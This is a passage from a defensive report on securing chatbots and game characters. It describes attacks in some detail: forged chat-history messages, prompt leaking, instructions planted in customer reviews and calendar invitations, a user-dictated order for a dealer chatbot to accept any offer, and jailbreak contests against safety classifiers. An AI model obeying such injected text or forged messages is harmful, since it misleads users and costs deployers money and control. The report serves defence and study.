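Forged messages are still generally more dangerous after these corrections. An exception is that, under the loose prompt, the Gemini models revealed their instructions more often in response to an ordinary user message (83%) than to a forged assistant message (60%).

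All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest was from the generation of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Current models resist ordinary prompt injection much better, but applications still leak their prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* reports that more than 80% of the applications on each platform it tested leaked their prompts. About 52% of the applications that leaked had instructions meant to prevent it.

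No one seems to have published a repeat of the forged-history experiment on 2026 models. They would not obviously do better. A forged system message gives the attacker the deployer's authority, so a model that obeys the deployer more faithfully may also be more likely to obey the forgery.

### Customer reviews in the context

Visitors can also write into the context without using the chat. Fifteen of the 17 plugins can copy text from the website to give the chatbot information about the site's products, and they copy whatever is visible, including customer reviews.

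Kaya and colleagues checked how often this happened at 100 randomly chosen online shops whose working chatbots were all built with the most popular plugin. Customers could post reviews or comments at 41 of the shops, and 36 displayed them on product pages. When the researchers asked about particular complaints, 13 chatbots gave details that came from reviews. The true number may be higher, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some refused to discuss customers. The researchers did not plant malicious reviews on real sites, so the 13 shops were exposed to an attack but may not have experienced one.

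The researchers tested the attack on their own bottle shop. They added a review containing an instruction to search the web for a competitor's bottles, then asked the chatbot an innocent question about the product. The chatbot looked up the competitor and displayed the links roughly 30–40% of the time when the software attached the review to the end of the system prompt, but only 6–13% of the time when the review arrived as a tool message, the role intended for outside data.

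Some of the more capable models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, were especially vulnerable to text attached to the system prompt. The researchers suggest that this is because these models are better at following instructions in the system prompt. Seven of the 15 plugins nevertheless presented website text as system messages, and only one used the tool role.

The safest solution is to leave reviews out of the context. The researchers wrote a program that uses a model to find the parts of a page where customers write. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right parts with one false positive, at about five cents a page. A shop whose customers want other buyers' opinions could instead send the reviews as tool messages, but some risk would remain.

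In a game, players' names, signs and chat messages need the same treatment. If the context has to identify the player in front of the shopkeeper, the software can use "player 3" there and put the real name into the finished line.

### Missing log entries and partial repairs

A website owner would have had trouble noticing any of this. When the researchers tested the eight plugins, none showed forged messages in the owner's dashboard. The dashboards displayed the chatbot's original greeting even if the visitor had replaced it, and they left out system messages. With three plugins, the owner could find the real conversation in the provider's logs, but would have needed a reason to look there. Only two of the plugins that copied website text recorded which passages they had given the model.

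Kaya and colleagues told the makers of the eight plugins about the forgery flaw in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin, which ran on about half of the affected sites, had moved the conversation history to its server and introduced stricter prompts that forbade coding. The maker of the second most popular replied that some features relied on being able to change messages. It left the flaw in place but now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other six makers had not fixed the flaw by the time the paper appeared.

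The study also found simpler faults. Four plugins sent the owner's system prompt to every visitor's browser in plain text, and the maker of one fixed this promptly. Another plugin, used on more than 130 sites, sent the owner's OpenAI key to the browser, and its maker only partly fixed the problem, even after a second warning.

The simplest fix is to keep the history on the server. If it must pass through the browser, the server can attach a signature to each message, calculated from the message and a secret that never leaves the server. When the message comes back, the server repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result doesn't match the signature. The signature has to cover the message's text, role, conversation and position. Otherwise a visitor could copy a genuine message from one conversation into another.

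The security firm Pen Test Partners found that the chatbot of the train company Eurostar properly checked only the latest messages in a conversation, so a visitor could alter older ones, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*. The chatbot also failed to verify conversation and message IDs. The possible damage was small because Eurostar had not connected the chatbot to customer records.

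CX Today's *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* says the flaws were fixed before the security firm published them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports an allegation that, during the disclosure process, the researchers were told their actions could look like blackmail.

A verified history guarantees that the labels are correct, but a visitor can still write an ordinary message in the style of a system message, and style affects how models respond.

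### Where the model runs

The deployer can send requests to the provider's service, run a model on its own servers, or put a small model on the player's device. Access control works very differently in the three cases.

| | Provider's service | Deployer's servers | Player's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits per player | The deployer's server sets them; the provider can limit the deployer's whole account | The deployer sets them | Nobody can reliably enforce them |
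| Monitoring | The provider and the deployer | The deployer | Nobody, unless the device sends reports |
| Repairs to the model | The provider can make them for all customers at once | The deployer makes them when it has a fix | The deployer makes them, but players must install the update |
| Cost of misuse | A higher bill for the deployer | Less capacity for other players | The player's own battery and electricity |

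**The provider's service** helps the deployer most. A provider can notice a new attack on one customer and protect the rest. Gao and colleagues also want providers to warn developers when unusually many devices use the same key, which would suggest that the key is inside an app. But the provider usually can't tell players apart unless the deployer sends an identifier for each, so the deployer is still responsible for per-player limits.

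An intermediary can take over some of this work. Of the 37 broken chatbots that Kaya and colleagues saw, 30 used plugins that the website's owner had to run with their own key, and only seven used plugins run by a specialist company. The specialists were better at keeping chatbots working but not reliably better at security, since the most popular plugin, whose history could be forged, was one of theirs.

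**Running the model on its own servers** gives the deployer full control over the model's version and players' data, and Epic now runs Fortnite's characters this way. The deployer also has to find and fix problems that a provider would otherwise handle. It still needs sessions and limits, because an unprotected server will answer requests from strangers.

**A model on the player's device** has no provider key to steal and creates no bill when someone misuses it. But the player has the whole system, so a player with enough skill can remove any limit in it. Ibrahim and colleagues failed to extract the instructions from two apps with models on the phone, but they usually worked by reading an app's network requests, which these apps had no need to send. Someone willing to take the app apart could probably still find the instructions.

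This may be acceptable in a single-player game, since a player who makes the shopkeeper misbehave mostly affects their own game. In a multiplayer game, other people's devices shouldn't trust a line just because it is labeled as coming from the shopkeeper's model. A player with a modified client could write the line by hand, and the squad would hear it in the shopkeeper's voice.

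## What the model's answers can set in motion

When a player only reads or hears a character's reply, a bad reply can offend, mislead or give away a secret, but it doesn't change the rest of the game. In many products, a reply can also trigger actions. A structured output can open a gate. A tool call, which is a request from the model for software to do something, can send a message to people outside the conversation. A promise about a price can cost the company money if a court enforces it. Mian and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on game characters, 20 of which describe a model that uses tools.

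A wrong sentence from the model becomes a security failure when the software that acts on it has permissions the user lacks. A player can't unlock a gate and a customer can't edit a price list, but the deployer's software can do both, so anyone who controls the model's reply can use those permissions. The model may also cause the failure by mistake, without an attacker. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the security non-profit OWASP, gives three causes: the model has functions it doesn't need, the functions have permissions they don't need, or nothing independently checks important actions. OWASP ranked this risk sixth in 2025, and SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it is third on the 2026 list.

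### The guard at the gate

Suppose a guard, like the one at Epic's tournament gate in Fortnite, should admit players who have reached level 10 and convinced him that they mean no harm. The model returns a line of dialogue and a decision, which must be "admit" or "refuse". The software ignores any other value, so nobody can talk the guard into handing over 1,000 gold, but an attacker who wants to get through the gate could still try to make the model return "admit".

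If the model judges both conditions, "admit" alone opens the gate. If the game's server looks up the player's level, "admit" opens the gate only if that level is 10 or above.

| Event | "Admit" opens the gate | Code also checks the level |
|---|---|---|
| A level-3 player charms the guard | Opens | Stays shut |
| A level-3 player claims to be level 12 | Opens if the model believes it | Stays shut |
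| The model misreads a level-3 player's level | May open | Stays shut |
| Another player's name contains an order to admit everyone | May open for anyone | May open for anyone at level 10 or above |
| A level-12 player announces that the test is over | May open | May open |
| A nearby sign contains an order to refuse everyone | May stay shut | May stay shut |

The check limits what a player gains by fooling the guard, but only for the condition that code can measure. It doesn't make the guard harder to fool, and it can't help a deserving player whom he wrongly refuses.

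If the code looks up the player's level using a name taken from the model's reply, a beginner can pass the check by convincing the guard that they are a higher-level player. The code should instead take the player's identity from the session. It should also let only that player through, because a gate left open for a minute can admit low-level players too.

A less serious problem is that the guard may say "Welcome, go on in" while the gate stays shut. The server can avoid this by checking the player's level before the model replies and stating in the prompt that this player may not enter, so the model only has to write the refusal. Arguing with the guard then has no effect on the gate.

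If the player has to be convincing, a designer can either accept that some players will cheat or replace that condition with something the game records, such as whether the player is carrying a letter from the captain. Checking for the letter is more secure, but it turns an open conversation into an ordinary quest.

### One generous guard in a shared economy

If the guard gives out items that players can trade, fooling him affects players who have never talked to him. Suppose he gives a rare sword to anyone who impresses him, and 200 players learn a phrase that always works. If each of them uses it 20 times in an evening, 4,000 new swords enter the game. The price collapses, and swords that other players spent weeks earning lose most of their value. The developer can't easily reverse this the next morning, because many of the new swords now belong to players who bought them honestly.

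*State-Inference-Based Prompting for Natural Language Trading with Game NPCs* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a merchant that divides the work between model and code. The model infers the stage of the trade and returns it with the merchant's line. When it reports that the player has confirmed the purchase, the game deducts the money and hands over the item. For the opening offer, the model writes a placeholder for the price, and ordinary code calculates the total and inserts it. In 100 trading dialogues, the prices were right 99.7% of the time and the merchant followed the rules about stages more than 97% of the time.

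This is a good way to prevent arithmetic mistakes, but it leaves gaps that a dishonest player could exploit. The placeholder covers only the opening offer. Once the player starts haggling, the merchant responds according to his personality, so the model apparently influences the price when the player is trying hardest to change it. The game also relies on the model to include the confirmation step that a sale needs. Code could enforce that order by storing the last stage.

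A developer who wants haggling can still limit the losses. If a sword's normal price is *v*, code refuses any sale below *f*, and the merchant can sell at most *n* swords a day, total discounts can't exceed *n*(*v* − *f*) a day. With a normal price of 50 gold, a minimum of 40 and 500 sales, that limit is 5,000 gold. If the merchant also buys swords, his highest buying price must be below his lowest selling price. Otherwise a player who can get him to sell at 40 and buy back at 45 makes 5 gold each time and can repeat the trade indefinitely.

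### Zhao Dali's imaginary child

*Where Winds Meet* connects its chatbot characters to a friendship system, and players soon found that they could use lies to fool the characters and manipulate the system. According to PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*, one player convinced the character Zhao Dali that the player's character was pregnant with his child, demanded child support, and then told him the child had died.

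A player of *Where Winds Meet* talked with Zhao Dali, an AI character, and found his grief funny. AllThings.How's *Where Winds Meet’s AI NPCs Are Already Being Pushed* reports that the conversation also raised the player's relationship with him through several tiers. Other players told a hungry family "I'll give you food", handed over nothing, and gained reputation anyway. The game presumably tracked what players were carrying, so its code could have withheld the reputation until they handed over the food.

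Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) reports that players also got past the winning conditions of some quests by turning a character's words into questions. But almost any friendly conversation eventually earned the same friendship rewards, so lying gained players little that they couldn't get honestly.

Within days, some players noticed that the characters had become stricter and that boatmen would discuss only boats. This may prevent stories about dead children, but a boatman could still believe a player's false promise to repair a boat, because that promise is on topic.

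### A one-dollar car and a bereavement fare

A reply can also cost the deployer money even if no software acts on it, because a customer may rely on it and then sue.

On 17 December 2023, according to Gizmodo, Chris Bakke posted that he had just bought a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. He had told a car dealer's chatbot in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. The chatbot then accepted his offer of $1 for the car, which Upworthy says sells for over $76,000 fully loaded.

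The dealer did not honor the deal, and Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) noted that the deal was not legally binding. Nobody seems to have tested this in court. The chatbot could only talk. If it had been able to create a sales order, the dealer would have had a $1 sale in its records and more work to undo the deal. Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, shut it down on that dealer's site. Its chief executive said the logs showed people trying for hours and failing far more often than they succeeded. The chat function later returned and, according to Upworthy, no longer seems to negotiate.

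In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website an honest question about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date. The chatbot linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and Air Canada refused the refund.

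In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy. The tribunal rejected what it took to be an argument that the airline's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Nobody has established that a language model invented the policy in the Air Canada case, though people often cite it as an example of that. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may well have been an older kind that repeats prepared answers. The tribunal's reasoning would apply to either kind, because the tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its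 website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

A small-claims decision from one province does not bind other courts. In his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman regrets how little the decision explains about why the airline was negligent. He also points to an earlier American case in which a court held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued.

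Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance on the chatbot's answer. Bakke would have had great difficulty doing so, because he had dictated the answer himself. A deployer probably faces more legal risk from ordinary customers who believe a plausible mistake than from jailbreaks, even though jailbreak screenshots get more attention. The placeholder method would help here too, because the model can hold the conversation while code inserts the current price or the approved wording of the refund policy.

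### Invitations that reach into the home

The attacker in the Watsonville case was the person typing, but with indirect prompt injection the user may be the victim. If the model is connected to the user's devices, its actions can have physical effects.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Google's Gemini assistants, using text in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Working only on their own accounts, they got the assistants to delete calendar events, start a video stream of the user, open windows and switch on a boiler. They rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high to critical, using a scoring scheme they adapted from a car-industry standard. This figure is not a success rate, and another team might have scored some threats differently. The demonstrations are stronger evidence because the assistants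 were already in public use.

The researchers told Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a June statement to them, Google called the techniques theoretical but said it had deployed defenses, including more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers estimated that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

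Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that these attacks aren't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on." Some of Google's defenses are fixed rules, including confirmations and limits on which tools the model can use in sequence. Google can update these rules faster than it can retrain a model.

### Giving the model less to do

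Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. OWASP's example is a shopping assistant that recommends products. It needs to read the product list, but it shouldn't be able to change the list or read any other table in the database. If the assistant handles orders, it should act with the permissions of the customer who is signed in, so that no customer can persuade it to return someone else's purchase. These limits make the assistant less helpful, because it will have to send some customers to a human for things it could easily have done.

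**Checks in ordinary code** are another safeguard. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* tells app makers not to rely on the model alone to decide whether an action is allowed, and to have the receiving service check every request. But developers have to write a rule for each action, and many of the judgments they want a language model to make, such as whether an apology sounds sincere, can't be written as rules.

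**User confirmation** works when the user is the likely victim. Someone who asks about tomorrow's meetings will probably object if the assistant asks whether to open the windows. It does nothing when the user is the attacker, since the player who persuaded the guard will also approve the action. It also interrupts people. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded users approve unsafe actions, and that reviewing an action by voice can be much harder than on a screen. A talking toy with no screen has to rely on voice, and its user may be only five years old.

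Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose separating the part of the system that reads untrusted text from the part that acts. Their principle is that once a model has read such text, the text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests nobody foresaw, and any discussion of the results |
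| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Changing the plan because of what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide up this way |
| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Simplicity, since the first model must handle text it can't see |
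| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and passes outside text to models without tools | Adapting to surprises while the program runs |
| Context minimization | Software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Answers that respond to the user's exact wording |

These designs can give firm guarantees about actions even if the model is easy to fool, but the guarantees don't cover everything the model writes. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss, a planned design stops a malicious calendar entry from adding a second recipient, but the entry can still change what the email says.

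Most of the six designs also assume that the danger comes from someone other than the user. A game character's main attacker is the player it is talking to, so letting the character choose only from a fixed list, and checking each choice in code, is usually more useful than an elaborate plan. The dual design suits other players' names and signs, because a model without tools could read them for the guard.

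Context minimization would have suited the car dealer. In the researchers' version of that case, the model turns the customer's message into a database search for current offers. The software then deletes the message, including any order to agree to a price of one dollar, before a model writes the answer from the search results. The customer sees the real offers but can't haggle, which may be fine for a dealer but wouldn't work in a game about bargaining.

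### A second model as referee

Some games need to judge actions that no programmer could list. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated game master for a simplified version of *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which players describe what they want to do in their own words. A second model, the judge, reads each description first and either passes it to the game master or rejects it with a reason.

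The researchers tested the judge with 11 kinds of persuasion, including begging, flattery, lies about the rules, and text that imitated the judge's verdict. They wrote ten prompts of each kind and sent each prompt 20 times. The judge usually refused, but how often it did depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.3 allowed forbidden actions much more often than the far smaller Gemma 2. Both are old models, and newer ones would probably do better.

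Nine experienced players also tried the game, and six thought the checks were easy or fairly easy to get around. All nine had actions rejected, and three doubted that the rejections were legitimate. The judge stopped a female character from exploring alone because she was a girl, though it allowed a male character to do the same. It also blocked a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost, on the grounds that ghosts are not physical. Adding a judge therefore makes the game somewhat less fair and removes some of the freedom that makes it fun, and it adds the cost and delay of another model call.

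The extra protection may also be smaller than it looks, because both models read the same words. If 5% of attacks fool the game master and 10% fool the judge, independent failures would mean that only 0.5% fool both. But the rate stays at 5% if every phrase that fools the game master also fools the judge.

Several of the researchers' test prompts tried to open a chest two squares away. The game stores its map as squares, so code could have measured the distance and refused every time, even if the player pleaded. The game would then need the judge only for questions such as whether an experienced thief can open a simple lock without tools.

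## Filtering what goes in and what comes out

Code can protect a gate or a price, but no programmer can list every sentence a character shouldn't say, so deployers also use filters. An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's reply before it reaches the user. Either can block the text, replace it with a prepared line or end the conversation.

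The output filter usually matters more, because a harmless request, such as one for British slang, should pass the input filter but can still lead to a bad reply. An input filter still helps by blocking attack phrases the deployer already knows about, which also saves the cost of generating a reply.

Most of the game-character research that Mian and colleagues reviewed uses neither and relies on personas. Besides the two papers with safeguards that run during play, only one used a moderation service, and only two raised jailbreaking by players as a concern. One of the two systems with safeguards was for children, and its developers had not tested it against hostile input. Commercial products may be better protected, as Epic's three layers for Darth Vader suggest, but few companies publish the details.

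### Word lists

The simplest filter compares the text with a list of forbidden words. It adds almost no cost or delay, and a developer can add a word within minutes. It misses any form of a word that isn't on the list, which may be how Vader's swearing got through. It also misses insults made of ordinary words.

In products that speak, text filters can also miss messages that are obscene only when read aloud. *Ottilie* (Chen, 2026) describes an AI host that Chen's company runs on the streaming site Twitch without a human operator. The host reads viewers' messages aloud before answering them. On the first night, several accounts sent strings that are meaningless in writing but obscene when spoken. Chen later replayed three of these messages with Twitch's own filter on its strictest setting in every category. The filter stopped none of them because it evaluates what a message means in writing.

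Chen then added her own input and output filters. For long forbidden words, the software strips everything except letters from the text before comparing, so spaces and punctuation can't disguise them. When it did the same for one three-letter word, it also removed ordinary messages containing "join", so short words now count only when they stand alone. Other patterns catch requests to say something many times, a method most of the spoken tricks used.

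The output filter covers everything the host might say aloud, including viewers' names and the prepared lines she uses when the model is slow. Deployers can easily forget to filter names, since the model doesn't write them. Chen doesn't report how many attacks got past the new filters or how many innocent messages they removed.

A filter could compare pronunciations instead of spellings, but this would cause its own false alarms because many innocent words sound like rude ones.

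### What the provider's settings leave out

Providers offer ready-made filters with adjustable settings. Microsoft's *Announcing key updates to Responsible AI features and content filters*, an older announcement, describes filters for both prompts and replies. Customers can set how severe the content in each category must be before the filter blocks it, and can add their own lists of forbidden terms or patterns. Microsoft required customers to apply for approval before switching the filters off.

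These settings save a small developer a lot of work, but they cover only general categories, such as sexual or hateful content, and the provider can't know what a particular product should avoid. For example, Chen's host stays in character by never describing herself with words such as "model", "input" or "output". The output filter blocks these words, which no provider would block for everyone.

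A deployer's own rules can also matter for safety. Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, gave dieting advice. *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025) proposes scanning replies for calorie counts, target weights and restrictive diets, as well as less obvious phrases such as "tone" and "shred". A general filter would let nearly all of this through, since most people can safely read a calorie count.

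The provider's filters can also block things the product needs. A murder mystery has to discuss murder, so its developer may have to loosen the violence setting and then add narrower rules. Developers can't adjust some filters. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its biology filter caught many requests that were almost certainly harmless and sent them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says Anthropic had deliberately included a safety margin, which it later narrowed. A developer making a biology quiz would have had to wait for that change.

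### Trained classifiers and judges

A classifier learns from labeled examples to tell acceptable from unacceptable text, so it can recognize an insult that contains no forbidden word. A judge, like the model that screened players' actions in *CriticaLLM*, follows written rules instead. A deployer can write a rule such as "no dieting advice" for a judge in a few minutes, whereas training a classifier takes many examples.

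*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared both types on five collections of safe and unsafe replies. The filters received each reply one sentence at a time, as they would while a model was still writing it. The table shows the average results across the collections.

| Filter | Type | Unsafe replies caught within two sentences | Safe replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | Trained | 90.5% | 7.4% |
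| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | Trained | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | Trained | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Judge | 66.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Trained | 58.1% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Judge | 53.6% | 9.0% |

The researchers built both SentGuard and one of the five collections, so the filter's lead might be smaller on other collections. Still, SentGuard has only 4 billion parameters and did better than two large commercial models. The gap narrowed when the filters received whole replies. SentGuard then scored 88.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.5 scored 86.1 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms.

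The very high false alarm rates come from test collections that include many borderline cases. A filter would probably flag a much smaller share of a game shopkeeper's remarks about swords.

A judge can also fail to return a verdict. When Anthropic used Claude to grade the results of a public jailbreaking contest, it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of the submissions for one question. The deployer's software needs a rule for such cases. The design in *Preventing Another Tessa* shows a reply only if it passes every check as safe, and otherwise refuses or hands the case on.

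In a cheaper version of this design, the model that writes the reply adds its own safety verdict at the end. This avoids paying for a second call, but an attacker who controls the reply may be able to control the verdict too.

### Harm spread over a conversation

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a harmful pattern spread across a conversation. Suppose a character in a children's game asks how old the player is, ten minutes later asks whether anyone else is at home, and later still suggests keeping their talks secret. Each line could belong in an innocent adventure story, but together they resemble grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them.

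A reply may be impossible to judge without the question it answers. "Yes, all of them" is harmless if a player asked whether the swords are for sale, but not if the player asked whether the members of some religion are criminals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context helps filter requests about weapons. Anthropic's earlier system checked requests and replies separately, while the new one used a single classifier that judged each reply together with the conversation before it. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the old one. These are small numbers, and the new classifier needed 50% more computing. The testers were also trying to extract information, which is quite different from a relationship that slowly becomes inappropriate. No one seems to have published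 measurements of how well filters detect grooming by a game character.

Rechecking the whole conversation after every reply takes more and more computation as the conversation grows. A deployer could instead check each new exchange and recheck the whole conversation after every ten. If the game clears the character's memory between rounds, as Fortnite does, the filter would need its own record of the conversation, which means storing more of what children say.

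### A million replies, a hundred of them bad

How often a filter's blocks are right depends on how common bad replies are, as well as on the filter's error rates. Suppose a game produces a million replies a day, of which 100 are bad, and its filter catches 95% of the bad replies and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the good ones. Each day the filter would block 95 bad replies and about 5,000 good ones, so only about 2% of its blocks would be right.

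| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good replies | About 5,000 | About 994,900 | 999,900 |

The filter blocks about 5,095 replies, and only 95 of those blocks (1.9%) are right. In general, if a share *r* of replies is bad, the filter catches a share *t* of them and it wrongly blocks a share *f* of the good ones, the share of blocks that are right is

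*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

For half of its blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block no more than about 1 in 10,500 good replies. Catching every bad reply would barely raise the share of correct blocks, because the wrong blocks come from good replies, which far outnumber bad ones.

During an attack, a much larger share of the same filter's blocks are correct. If users share a phrase that raises the number of bad replies to 10,000 in a day, the filter blocks 9,500 of them but lets 500 through. It also blocks about 4,950 good replies, so 66% of its blocks are correct.

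Whether 5,000 wrong blocks are acceptable depends on what a block does. If it makes the shopkeeper say "Let's get back to business", a player will hardly notice. If it ends the conversation, false alarms are a serious nuisance. With a 0.5% chance of a false alarm per reply, 22% of innocent 50-reply conversations would end early. Banning players automatically after one block would be indefensible, since nearly all the banned players would be innocent.

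Mistaken blocks also affect some players more than others. A filter that blocks any mention of suicide may stop a character from replying when a distressed player needs a prepared reply like the one Rufus gave.

### When a second filter helps

If the game adds a second filter with the same error rates, the benefit depends on whether the two filters make mistakes on the same replies and whether one flag is enough to block a reply.

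| Setup | Bad replies missed per day | Good replies blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 5 | 5,000 |
| Two unrelated filters, either can block | 0.25 | 10,000 |
| Two unrelated filters, both must agree | 10 | 25 |
| Two filters that make identical mistakes | 5 | 5,000 |

As with the game master and its judge, the two filters' miss rates can be multiplied only if their mistakes are unrelated. In general, the chance that both miss a bad reply is the chance that the first misses it times the chance that the second misses it *given that the first did*. If the second filter misses 60% of whatever gets past the first, three bad replies a day still get through. This is probably closer to reality, since replies that one filter misses are often hard for others to catch.

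Filters that work differently are more likely to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared two separate classifiers with a probe of the protected model's internal activity. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores matched a classifier's less closely than the two classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A deployer that uses a model through an API normally can't build a probe, but it can choose a judge from a different model family, as *Preventing Another Tessa* recommends.

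Some weaknesses affect every filter that checks only text. A word list, a classifier and a judge might all pass a name that is obscene only when spoken.

Requiring both filters to agree before blocking can reduce costs as well as wrongful blocks. In Anthropic's newest design, the probe, which uses little compute, checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more. The design can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because a flag leads only to a second check.

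### What filtering costs in live speech

A filter that waits for the whole reply can use all the context, but the player hears nothing in the meantime. Yu and colleagues used an average reply of 160 tokens, divided into 16 pieces, and their filter took 36 milliseconds per check. If the model writes 40 tokens a second, their figures imply the following delays before the first words are ready.

| Method | Delay before the first words | What the player might hear |
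|---|---|---|
| Check the whole reply first | 4.04 seconds | Only replies that passed in full |
| Check each piece before releasing it | 0.29 seconds | Early pieces of a reply that later turns bad |
| Check while the voice is speaking | Almost none | Words the filter hasn't checked yet |

The second method works well if the model keeps writing while the filter checks. In the researchers' simulation, this added only 36 milliseconds, compared with 576 milliseconds if the model paused for every check. But their filter recognized only about 80% of unsafe replies from the first sentence, so the opening of many others would already have been sent. That opening would often, but not always, be harmless.

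Some products check individual tokens. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured two old models, a smaller one that took 9.8 milliseconds per token and a larger one that took 99.2. A filter that takes 36 milliseconds per token could keep up with the larger model but would slow the smaller one to about a quarter of its normal speed. People speak only three or four tokens a second, so the delay matters mainly before a character starts talking.

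Amazon's cloud service holds text back by default until a filter has checked it, which adds delay but is more accurate, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). Microsoft also offers a faster mode that releases text immediately, but in that mode it guarantees a warning only within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. Most spoken replies are shorter than that, so the guarantee is of little use for live speech.

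OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes output checks that run on the transcript every 100 characters and again at the end, while the reply is playing. OpenAI says this "often" cuts off unsafe speech before the user hears it. If the model writes 150 characters a second, the voice speaks 15 a second, and both start together, the first check begins after 0.67 seconds. If that check takes 0.1 seconds, the voice has spoken 11 characters by the time it finishes, enough for a slur at the start of the reply. A judge that takes a full second would let through about 25 characters. A slur in the second sentence would be much easier to stop, because the text would be far ahead of the voice.

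Running the first check after 20 characters would help catch slurs near the start of a response, though the filter would have less context. The deployer could also play a recorded "Hm, let me think" while the first check runs.

Checking what the player says takes time too. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) reports a delay of 250–320 milliseconds for transcribing speech and then checking the text. The transcript loses clues such as whispering and typically gets 8–12% of words wrong in noisy conditions. With OpenAI's voice models, the transcript may arrive only after the model has started to answer. A deployer can switch off automatic replies and check the input first, but this makes the player wait longer. OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide* for Python developers lists only output checks as a built-in option for voice.

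In a slow product, the filter adds only a small part of the delay. Chen's host took about 10 seconds to answer a viewer on inexpensive hardware, and the model spent more than 8 of those seconds producing its first sentence. The host read the viewer's message aloud before answering to make the delay feel natural, and the attackers exploited this on the first night.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

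The strongest evidence that trained filters can withstand determined attackers comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters on examples that a model generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. They built the filters to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably extract detailed answers to most questions about a dangerous subject, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

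Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method of getting past its prototype filters on all ten test questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by a modest 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming were done on an earlier version, not this one.

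In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a model protected by classifiers answer eight questions it was meant to refuse, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but then four people got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal. The participants had some advantages over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't repair the classifiers during the contest.

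Cunningham and colleagues then tested several successors. They counted a weakness as serious if one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary requests refused | Extra computing, relative to the earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
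| Replies judged in context | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
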